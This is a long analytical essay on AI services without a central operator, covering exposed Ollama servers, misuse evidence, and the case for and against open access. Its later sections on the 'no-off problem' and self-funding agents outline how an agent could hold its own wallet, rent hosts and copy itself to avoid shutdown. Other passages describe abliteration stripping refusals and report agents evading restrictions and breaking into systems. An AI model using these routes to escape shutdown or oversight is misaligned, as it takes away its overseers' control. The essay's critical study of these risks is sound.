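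POKT Network divides the work between suppliers, who run the machines, and gateways, which deal with customers and spread requests among suppliers. Its designers built it to answer requests for blockchain data and have proposed using it for AI inference too. It has handled more than 740 billion requests since 2020, but that figure reflects its blockchain business, not its use for AI. If one gateway turns a customer away, another can still accept them. But if almost everybody used the same gateway, its refusal would have nearly the same effect as an operator's.

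Telegram's Cocoon has an operator for now, because its own team still runs the proxies and approves the models.

Lin and Zhang propose starting their Open Inference Market with a single operator, which would hand over four powers in stages. They argue that a useful service at first needs someone answerable for delivery. Each stage would come with evidence that outsiders can check.

| Power | How participants would take it over | Evidence to publish |
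|---|---|---|
| Owning the machines | Independent owners supply graphics cards | Share of jobs that they serve |
| Writing the records | Both sides sign receipts, and outsiders monitor the log | Sample receipts and any missing or conflicting records |
| Judging the work | Auditors outside the gateway issue verdicts, which hosts can appeal | Detection and false-flag rates |
| Releasing payments | Several operators accept the same receipts and verdicts | Payments between operators and results of disputes |

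Lin and Zhang regard BeeNet, which has a central operator, as an example of the first stage. The later stages are only a proposal. The milestones make the plan easier to check than a promise to decentralize by a certain date. They warn that progress on one power doesn't complete the others. The four powers don't include deciding who may use the service and which models it offers, so an operator could hand over all four and still refuse a customer at the gateway.

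The plan's last stage has several operators, so that the network can keep running if any one of them closes. A customer refused by one operator might find another, much as with POKT's gateways. The service would still have operators, though, and each would be a business that a court could order to act.

### Servers left open by accident

The largest measured group of AI servers with no common operator formed without anyone designing it. The servers run Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Anyone who finds an exposed server can often use it without a password, at the owner's expense.

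SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports how many people have done this. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines. They searched for Ollama servers over 293 days and recorded which models the servers offered and which networks they were on. They found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to coverage of the study in The Hacker News (2026).

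The total is much larger than the number of servers available at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations. A smaller group of 5,000 capable servers was online 87% of the time on average. Someone who wants free computing would therefore find thousands or low tens of thousands of useful servers in this accidental network.

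Even the larger number is uncertain. Home internet addresses often change, so the scans may have counted some machines more than once. The scans also looked only for Ollama and would have missed models served by other programs. About 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could call outside tools, but that doesn't show that the owners had connected any. The scans also couldn't show how many strangers had used the open hosts.

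SentinelLABS rightly concludes that central action could not turn off this layer as a whole, but its figures suggest that a few companies could shut down a good part of it. The largest cloud companies carried 32% of the hosts, or about 56,000, and a cloud company can disable a customer's server. The servers that stay online longest also tend to behave like cloud services. Servers on home connections are harder to shut down, because the owner may not know that the server is open, and a security team that notices it may have no authority to act.

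The same models turned up almost everywhere, and the three most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, however the researchers counted. 4-bit quantization was used in 72% of the model copies. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", because responsibility is spread over thousands of households while everyone depends on models from a few laboratories. But this dependence doesn't give the laboratories control. What Meta publishes next will affect many of these servers, but Meta can't change or withdraw the Llama files they already have.

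### Nobody can, nobody will, or nobody knows who

People who say that nobody can stop an AI service may mean that nobody has the power to stop it, that those who have the power won't use it, or that nobody knows who has it. These situations call for different responses and can have different legal consequences.

Published weights are the clearest case of a model that no one can withdraw. Once enough people have downloaded the file, its developer can't get it back, even under a court order. Running services are less often impossible to stop, because every machine has an owner who can unplug it. But there may be no one who can act for all the machines together, as with MeshLLM or the open Ollama servers.

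A service that someone could control but is unwilling to can look much like one that nobody can control. Bittensor's key holders could pause the blockchain to stop misuse on one subnet, but this would also halt 127 others. Chutes can suspend any user, but its terms state that it doesn't review prompts in advance and has no duty to monitor. Such parties may act once they receive a complaint or a court order, or fear for their reputation. OpenRouter could have disconnected Phala at any time but did so only after the news of a breach.

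Even if someone has the power to intervene, others can't ask them to if nobody knows who they are. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19% of the Ollama hosts, depending on the method. Even where the network is known, the person responsible for the host may not be. An internet provider can often match an address to a customer, so an investigator with legal authority might be able to identify the person responsible for one server, but could hardly do so for tens of thousands. Bittensor's unnamed key holders are easier to trace because they share an employer.

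A network's developers may find it convenient to blur these differences, since saying they can't intervene is more comfortable than admitting they won't. Anyone can check the claim by finding out who last changed the software and whether anyone could have stopped them. In 2026, two people with keys could change Bittensor's software, and no vote could prevent it.

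## When nobody can refuse a user: misuse and freedom of access

AI companies refuse some requests and some customers. A service with no operator can't do this reliably, because a user turned away by one host can go to another. It is therefore open to people who want help with a crime, as well as to people whom a company or government would have excluded for bad reasons. Whether such a service does more harm than good depends mostly on how much misuse operators prevent and how much harm misusers could cause without the service. There is some evidence about what operators prevent but hardly any about what misusers would do instead.

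### What operators do about misuse

| Measure | What the developer or operator does | What remains without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline some requests | The refusals, until somebody removes them from a copy |
| Filters | Runs separate software that checks requests and answers | Filters that individual hosts choose to run |
| Account bans | Closes the accounts of people who break the rules | Refusals by single hosts |
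| Logs | Keeps requests and looks for patterns in them | Whatever each host happens to keep |
| Reports to the authorities | Passes on evidence of crimes | Reports from single hosts |
| Staged release | Gives a new model to selected customers first | Nothing, once the weights are public |

A company can respond to misuse in several ways at once. In 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

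In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), OpenAI described two influence operations whose accounts it had banned. One came from Russia and targeted Latin America. It ran a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people who apparently did not know who was behind it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have produced much of the center's published research themselves.

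The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest level of a scale that researchers use, and it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level (CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*).

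The other operation came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real outlets, which published nearly 100. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing articles a few years earlier.

The bans seem to have come late, as the Iranian articles began appearing in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts. The Russian group used AI for only a minority of its work and could have continued without it. OpenAI noted that both groups' methods largely resembled those of influence operations before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

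OpenAI's control of the service clearly did provide evidence. The Russians' reports gave its investigators an inside account of the operation, including requests for help finding incidents the operators could falsely take credit for. OpenAI shared information about both groups with the authorities. If the operators had sent the same requests to strangers' machines, each host could have read the ones it received, but would have seen only fragments and had little reason to investigate.

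Closing an account also doesn't stop its owner from going elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI wrote about its activities in October 2024. The group had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that seemed to use several models.

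### The argument against access without an operator

The objection to operator-free services can be set out in four premises:

1. Operators stop a meaningful share of misuse.
2. A service without an operator loses this protection.
3. The people whom operators stop could not do as well by other means.
4. The added harm is greater than the benefit of keeping the service open to everyone.

Nobody has measured what share of misuse operators stop. OpenAI can list only the operations it caught, and in October it did not disclose how many accounts it had closed. Tests of refusals give a partial answer. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit Hadley founded. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, each to a single question with no follow-up. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned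 that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% of requests for the same thing when the user claimed to be doing research.

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a larger test, with 627 requests and 134 models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer, another 51 gave some useful advice and only two provisionally passed. A model that refused hundreds of requests could still fail by answering one. A user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for one who claimed to be a safety researcher. Trained refusals therefore seem to stop candid or careless people much more often than those who lie. The group has an interest in the results because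 it is asking governments to support benchmarks such as its own.

Both tests measured only models. They left out account bans and investigations, so operators could be more effective than these results suggest. The tests also show that refusals don't depend on an operator. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. An unmodified open-weight model will refuse the same requests on a stranger's machine as on a company's server with the same settings.

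The difference is that nobody can prevent a host from offering a modified copy. *Abliteration* alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. In the October test, all 13 abliterated models failed. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterward. The pilot included two models stripped of their refusals, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found that modified models complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified ones, which complied 19.2% of the time on average.

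Such models are easy to find. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News from spring 2026, counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism later counted more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The second count used a broader description, so the difference between the two does not measure growth.

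A model that never refuses may still give bad answers. Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model perform measurably worse, and the October test recorded only whether a model provided what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. The evidence still supports the second premise, except that an operator-free service keeps the refusals of any unmodified model it offers. It can't keep out models whose refusals have been removed, and it loses bans and investigations altogether.

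### What open weights cause and what hosting adds

The third premise, that misusers could not do as well by other means, is much harder to support. For a given kind of misuse, the harm that operator-free hosting adds can be written as

added harm = N × (s₁ − s₀) × h,

where N is the number of people who try, s₁ their chance of success with the service, s₀ their chance with the best alternative and h the harm from each success. If a fraudster can write equally convincing emails with a small model on a laptop, s₁ equals s₀, and the service adds nothing however many emails it writes. For somebody who would not have tried without the service, s₀ is zero.

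Critics often compare AI with a search engine. Hadley's group tested this by having an AI agent run equivalent web searches, collect what a competent person would find in a similar time, and compare it with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate material that somebody could act on. This is good evidence that an AI model can offer more than a search, although a model needed only one such answer to be counted. But at least 13 of the 15 still had their safety training, since the pilot included only two models with it removed. The test therefore doesn't show that misusers would gain anything more by moving to a service without an operator.

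The relevant alternative is whatever other AI the person could use, and that depends on the size of the model. An eight-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops. Hadley contrasts such models with one that has 2.8 trillion weights, which nobody could run on ordinary home hardware. At 4 bits per weight, its weights alone would take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill about 15 of the 96-gigabyte graphics cards that Solberg used for cryptographic proofs.

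| What the user wants | What they can do already | What operator-free hosting adds |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | Run any version at home, offline | Almost nothing, and strangers may read the prompts |
| A large open-weight model, and the user has money and skill | Rent machines and load any version | A way around the rental company's checks |
| A large open-weight model, and the user has neither | Use a company's service | Access that no company can withdraw |
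| A closed model | Use the developer's service or a reseller | Nothing, because hosts don't have the weights |

Open weights make private, unmonitored use possible, and operator-free hosting mainly gives people access to large models they can't run themselves. Hadley warns that a frontier model with its safeguards removed, served from a permissive country to anyone with an account, would combine the strongest capabilities with no refusals. He presents this as a future danger and has not measured it.

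At least one company already sells something similar. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, with their refusals removed, through a web browser or an API. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce attackers' behavior to move quickly. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares the models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The company offers customers a moderation layer and is working on ways to prevent violence, but had not introduced robust identity checks.

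A person without the hardware to run a large uncensored model can therefore still use one today through a company that runs the service. The harm that an operator-free network adds depends on how strictly a country regulates such companies. The network adds little for that person while these companies stay open and ask customers few questions. It would matter more if regulators closed them or made them check their customers, because it would then be the main remaining way to get access.

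The difference between large and small models also changes over time. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argued that rules based on the computing power behind advanced AI would become less effective as smaller models became more capable. He cited an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. If the memory needed to run such a model fell at the same rate, which is far from certain, a capability that now takes 15 graphics cards would fit on one card in just under three years. People who had needed a stranger's machine to run it could then use their own, though hosting would still matter for newer and larger models.

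The most capable models remain closed, so an operator still controls the best tool for some crimes. The British and American government institutes that test AI compared Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with its American rivals before Moonshot released its weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step cyberattack, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5, Hadley reports. But according to WXXI News, the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. A company that restricts a dangerous capability may therefore only delay attackers by some months, giving defenders time to prepare.

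### How much harm has followed

Hadley writes that his group's tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't show how many of the people used models stripped of their safeguards or machines without an operator, and a link to a death doesn't establish that the death depended on the AI's help.

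The group's October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News. WXXI News describes someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives, but this claim doesn't prove there was a plot.

This near absence of cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a company's chatbot. A model on a home computer leaves no logs with a provider, and Hadley points out that prosecutions lag months or years behind the conduct. Investigators are therefore most likely to miss the cases that would show harm from unmonitored access. But they can't count cases they haven't seen, and it is hard to disprove a claim that harm is happening undetected.

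Researchers also disagree about how much terrorists would gain. In Hadley's summary, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and accessible. Hadley replies that an abliterated model on private hardware fits that description very well. His reply is reasonable for a home computer but weaker for a network of strangers, where an ordinary host can read the prompt and the user doesn't know who the host is. A careful terrorist would have good reason to avoid such a network unless it used protected hardware that he trusted. An isolated and careless person might not consider the risk. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, worries less about the information itself than about models that cheerfully encourage such people.

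There is evidence that cybercriminals are interested in AI models that won't refuse them, but not of how much damage has followed. On one criminal forum, a user wanted a model that would help with scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. Yet OpenAI's 2025 report found that a scam network apparently based in Cambodia had been using OpenAI's models to make its existing work more efficient. Ordinary tasks such as translation and polite emails rarely look criminal, so an operator may not refuse them. Not having an operator probably matters more for writing harmful software or breaking into systems, where a company's model is more likely to refuse.

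The evidence is thinnest for child sexual abuse imagery. No published figure separates images made on home computers from those made on company services or strangers' machines. WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to generate deepfake abuse material despite the safeguards. Operators therefore fail to stop some of it, but the report doesn't measure how much more would appear if there were no operators. An operator can also report the people who try, as Chutes says it does under US law. In a network with no operator, reporting would depend on individual hosts looking at their traffic and choosing to tell someone. Losing those reports could be serious even if the number of images did not change, because investigators would lose leads to offenders who may also be abusing children.

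### The argument for access without an operator

Supporters of operator-free access can set out their reasoning in the same way:

1. Many people have good reasons to want an AI service that nobody can close to them.
2. Operators, and the governments that give them orders, sometimes exclude such people unjustly.
3. Milder protections, such as clear rules, appeals and competing companies, are not enough.
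4. The benefit is greater than the added harm.

Privacy is the reason supporters mention most often, and a company has to read its customers' requests to look for misuse. OpenAI found the Russian operators' reports because it could read their requests to ChatGPT. The same access also exposes a patient's questions or a journalist's notes. Removing the operator doesn't remove this risk if an unknown host can read the prompts instead. Running a model on one's own computer gives much better privacy, and protected hardware gives some privacy on someone else's machine. Privacy is therefore a strong argument for open weights but a much weaker one for letting any stranger act as a host.

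Companies also refuse people who have done nothing wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate. CBS News reports that Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Law enforcement agencies may also use modified models to simulate attacks.

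A company like Hugging Face can probably run such models itself. A small hospital under attack or an independent security researcher may not have the machines, and could use either an operator-free network or a commercial service such as Abliteration.ai. Most of the misuse in the evidence, and most of the benefits, would be possible with open weights alone. Operator-free hosting makes a difference mainly for people who can't afford to run a large model and whom every company has turned away.

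People living under censorship may be in that position. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, points out that China's government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. People also clearly want models in places where the developers don't sell them. The unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited met this demand, though often with a different model from the one advertised. A network that let users check which model they were getting would serve these customers better, though it could offer only open-weight models. Users would also need to be able to reach the network, and a government that blocks a company's website can block a network's gateways too. A model that has already been downloaded works without any connection.

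A developer can also build censorship into a model by training it to avoid a political subject, and the restriction remains in the weights wherever the model runs. A rule against all models with weakened refusals would apply equally to somebody in a free country who modifies the model to discuss that subject and somebody who modifies it to get instructions for a bomb.

The broadest argument is about power. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, objects that a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever." Operator-free access would reduce the difference in access between those who can afford a data center and those who can't, but only for models whose weights are public. The best models are closed, so people still wouldn't all have access to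 the same ones.

Hadley also thinks that AI lets small groups challenge much larger organizations, including states, but he is writing about violent groups. The same service might give a dissident group and a terrorist cell the same advantage, so whether the advantage is desirable depends on who gains it.

Clifton and colleagues wanted to spread power in a different way. They cited the 4,000 Google employees who petitioned the company in 2018 not to help develop autonomous warfare. Google gave up a military contract, but the employees had no vote, so managers could still reverse the decision. Clifton and colleagues proposed organizations whose members would make binding decisions, including who may use a model. Members would share the power to refuse users, so the proposal doesn't support a service in which nobody has that power. They also acknowledged that a coordinated group could buy enough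 votes to take control, and cited an informal survey in which 79% of participants in such organizations were men aged 20 to 40.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The best recent test of the fear of arbitrary exclusion came on June 12, 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of one of these models, but its effect was wider. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration revoked public access because of security fears. The government used export controls to do this, and the models returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026),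 so customers who had broken no rule lost access for 19 days.

Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would give its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access under pressure from the administration and objected to making such restrictions the long-term default. The two cases suggest that the dispute with Anthropic was not an isolated one.

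The government's power to do this was also unclear to outsiders. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. It explicitly created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described the government's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of individual interventions without clear rules.

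These facts support the premise that governments will sometimes use operators to exclude people without a fair process, but they don't show that the security fears were unfounded. The models' return after 19 days would make sense if the government had overreacted, but also if it had obtained changes that reduced the risk.

The June order is evidence that governments can cut people off from AI models, but it offers little support for operator-free hosting as the remedy. Anthropic had never published the weights of either model, so an operator-free network could not have served them during the withdrawal. Anthropic's customers could have switched to an open-weight model, but most of them could have bought access to one from an ordinary company. If the government had instead ordered companies to stop serving an open-weight model, an operator-free network could have kept it available.

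Many critics of the order also wanted better rules rather than no operator. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and objected that the government had acted after the fact, but it agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. On this view, the government should publish a standard, decide before a model is released and allow appeals. The James Madison Institute is more pessimistic. It warns that a government with a veto over new models could extract concessions from their developers, which might be reasonable at first but eventually restrict speech. Appealing to a court helps only where courts are independent, so better rules look much more adequate for a customer in the United States than for one in a country that already censors AI.

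Opponents of operator-free access see the same episode as evidence that an operator is useful. Hadley contrasts Fable 5, which a company could withdraw when a government thought it dangerous, with open-weight models, which nobody can recall. If the government's fear had been justified, the order might have prevented serious harm.

### Mistakes that can be corrected

Opponents can concede that open weights cause most of the danger and still object to adding hosts. Their best argument is that some mistakes are harder to correct than others. The US government restored the two models within three weeks, but if an operator-free network turned out to help people commit terrible crimes, nobody could cut off their access in the same way. A large model that now needs 15 graphics cards may also be much more dangerous than the small ones misusers can run at home, so the small number of known attacks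 involving stripped small models is limited reassurance. Opponents can therefore argue that the largest models should stay expensive and difficult to run until society knows more.

Supporters can reply that June's mistake, if it was one, was easy to correct only because the government chose to correct it. A government that wants to silence its critics will not restore their access after 19 days. Those critics need a service that is already running when the order comes, and if it has an operator, the government could force the operator to shut it down. Supporters can add that keeping large models expensive is a weak safeguard, because it stops a poor student but not a criminal organization or a foreign intelligence agency. For example, both influence operations whose bans OpenAI announced in October had the means to continue without ChatGPT.

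Both replies depend on the same unknown quantity, s₁ − s₀, the improvement in a misuser's chance of success. Benchmarks show that stripped models comply, and OpenAI's reports show that criminals and propagandists also use services with operators, but neither measures this improvement. A direct study would give similar people the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Some would use a large model without refusals, and others would use the best alternatives: a small stripped model, an ordinary company's service and a search engine. If the groups did equally well, hosting would add little harm for that task. If the large model helped much more, opponents would have a stronger case for controlling who can run it, although the study would not measure how many people would attempt the real task.

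Crime statistics are unlikely to show soon whether AI services that nobody controls make misuse more likely to succeed. These services probably still account for so little AI use that even a large increase in each misuser's chance of success might not appear in national figures.

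## AI agents and models that nobody can switch off

Switching off an AI can mean stopping one copy of a model, stopping a service that runs many copies, or making the weights unavailable so that nobody can start a new copy. Whoever controls a machine can stop the copy on it. Stopping a service requires control of enough of its machines, or of something they all depend on. Nobody can reliably recall weights once a developer has published them, but closing the services that run a large model would still leave most people unable to use it.

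Some networks split a model across many machines, as Petals did. The model keeps running as long as at least one host of every part is online. Suppose a network divides a model into 10 parts and 20 machines hold each part. If each machine independently has an 80% chance of going offline, all 10 parts stay available with probability (1 − 0.8^20)^10, or about 89%, though the network could serve far fewer people. But someone who knew which machines held which part could stop the service by shutting down the 20 machines, out of 200, that held any one part, at least until other hosts loaded that part from a saved file.

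### The no-off problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) examines models that strangers train together over the internet. Participants contribute computing power under rules that software enforces, and in return they receive credentials that let them use the finished model or sell access to it. The "No-Off Problem" is that no single party can halt such a model. Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops systems of this kind.

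The credentials would be worth little if somebody could copy the finished model and serve it more cheaply from a data center. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take at least as much computing as training a new model. He leaves the method for later work. If the method worked, there would be no copies outside the network, so shutting down the network would also shut down the model.

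Closing the network would be difficult, however. Participants would have to withdraw at about the same time, and in large enough numbers that the rest could not run the model. If the model were valuable, participants would earn money by staying, and newcomers could earn money by replacing those who left. Long adds that a model good at influencing people could recruit more machines, even if it had no self-awareness.

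He describes one emergency measure for a network that relies on deposits and occasional checks. Opponents could join during training, submit false updates and forfeit their deposits. With enough money, they could ruin the training run. If checks were nearly perfect and took little compute, this would no longer work, and the only remaining option might be to disrupt communications physically. Better verification would therefore protect a dangerous model from sabotage as well as customers from dishonest hosts. False updates would also not affect a model that had already finished training.

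In 2024 no system had all the features that Long considered necessary for training the largest models this way. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that startups had trained models with about 10 billion weights on graphics cards on different continents, but with some central coordination. Long expects paid networks to gather far more computing power than any company. He points out that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 cards that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware, but its miners mostly use chips that can only compute hashes and cannot train models.

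Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to keep their lead because large-scale use still depends on specialized chips, and fast memory alone accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones. The researchers therefore think export controls will remain useful. Training runs may become harder to detect. The machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronized only every 38 minutes, and organizers could lengthen the intervals to hide the pattern. A network that splits a model across machines to answer requests can't hide this way, because its machines must exchange data for every token.

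### How an agent could pay for itself

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action and carries it out, for example by sending a message or making a payment. Most agents stop when the person paying the bills stops paying, but an agent could avoid this.

1. The developer starts the program in a TEE, where it creates the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. If the protection works, neither the developer nor the host can read the key.
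2. The agent sells work or issues a token, and the money goes into the wallet.
3. The program signs payments for its machine and for its use of a model. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using a smart contract as the account, with rules that set aside part of the income for renting computing power.
4. The agent rents further machines and copies its program, memory and key to them, so that no single host can end it.

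A smart contract can hold the agent's money, but running a large model on a blockchain is far too expensive, so the agent still has to run on somebody's machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can't stop the host from unplugging that machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without anyone's permission, but administrators can still shut down its servers. A host able to break the TEE might also steal the wallet's key and the money.

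Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding if its expected income at least equals its costs:

income ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts.

To survive attempts to remove it, the agent must also start new copies faster than others shut them down. Even that may not be enough if all the copies depend on one company's model, because that company could stop them all at once. A shared wallet creates a similar weakness, because a developer who can empty it can cut off every copy's hosting. Qu and colleagues still expect shared wallets to appear before fully independent ones because sharing lets developers profit.

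### What the builders want

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks and panels. The main motive for deploying them was distrust of people. One interviewee said investors trusted agents that held their own keys because no human could suddenly sell the assets. Another had built an agent that ran entirely in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and posted on Twitter from an account the developer could not log in to.

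Other interviewees described much less independence. One pointed out that the models did not run on a blockchain and that the agents acted through centralized platforms. Another said most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data or API access.

Hu and colleagues found a dilemma in these accounts. A shutdown switch lets somebody stop a faulty agent, but it also restores the human control that the design was meant to remove. Without a switch, people must trust a language model that can make mistakes or be manipulated. Even with a working switch, it is very hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and won't restart elsewhere. The researchers recruited known developers and people those developers recommended, so the study is better evidence of what builders want than of how their agents perform.

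### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala launched Spore.fun in December 2024 to see whether agents could survive and reproduce on their own. Each agent issued a token, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to pay for Phala's protected machines. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly different settings. One that failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

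For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 of the original agent's posts from January to April 2025, traced the tokens on the blockchain, and held two interviews with core developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Automated traders known as snipers caused much of the trouble by watching the wallets that funded new agents and buying up each token the moment it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers first spread the launch money over seven candidate tokens. After legitimate users complained, the developers wrote a second patch that abandoned suspicious launches and announced a token only once demand looked normal. Hu and Rong consider these repairs crucial to the survival of later generations. People on X also discovered that repeating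 an insult often enough would fill the agent's memory with it and make the agent start using it.

The agents needed patches from the developers, although Phala advertises that they evolve "without human intervention." They also needed accounts on X, which limits daily posts and can suspend automated accounts. The developers kept a switch that could stop any agent. The rules for reproducing worked as planned, so the experiment shows that software can launch copies of itself and pay to keep them running. But the money came from people speculating on tokens, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an agent could support itself by selling useful work.

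### Conditions for survival

An agent without a sponsor needs an income, willing hosts and access to a model's weights. It must also avoid any control point that would let somebody stop it. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully independent agent yet existed.

**Income.** Agents are getting better at paid work, but an agent can complete a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend. In one case they cite, an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI developer, says its M2.5 model costs $1 an hour to run. At that rate, running continuously for a week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else.

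A large balance in an agent's wallet doesn't prove that the agent can earn enough to cover its costs either. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labeled as AI and examined ten investment projects closely. Most agents did not trade by themselves. Their treasuries held over $30 million in paper gains, while the people who had bought their tokens had lost $191.7 million in total.

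Smaller trials suggest the same. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer agents raised less for charity than the previous year's, partly because people were no longer in the chat to help them. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, mostly because their deposits ran out, but it doesn't give the number still running. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the founder of another project said that thousands of its agents were running and using up $1,000 server credits within minutes, though this measures their spending, not their income. There may be exceptions. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a secondhand account of six agents that started with $600 each, one of which was still running.

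**Hosts.** Some model services and cloud companies accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can pay them without a bank account, but they can still refuse to serve it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tested software that rents servers and copies itself to them after a person starts the first server. The test used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so it could not show whether real companies would keep renting to the software.

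An agent can keep a copy of an open-weight model that no developer can withdraw, but it has to pay for enough memory to run the model, which is expensive for the largest ones. A small model is cheaper to run, but the agent would probably earn less with it. An agent could instead pay to use a closed model, but it could then run only as long as the model's developer allowed.

Avoiding control points is probably the hardest condition to meet, because earning money usually means dealing with platforms that can close an account. Import AI (2026) reports that in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and exchanged messages through a German wiki, but their activity fell sharply a day after the company found out.

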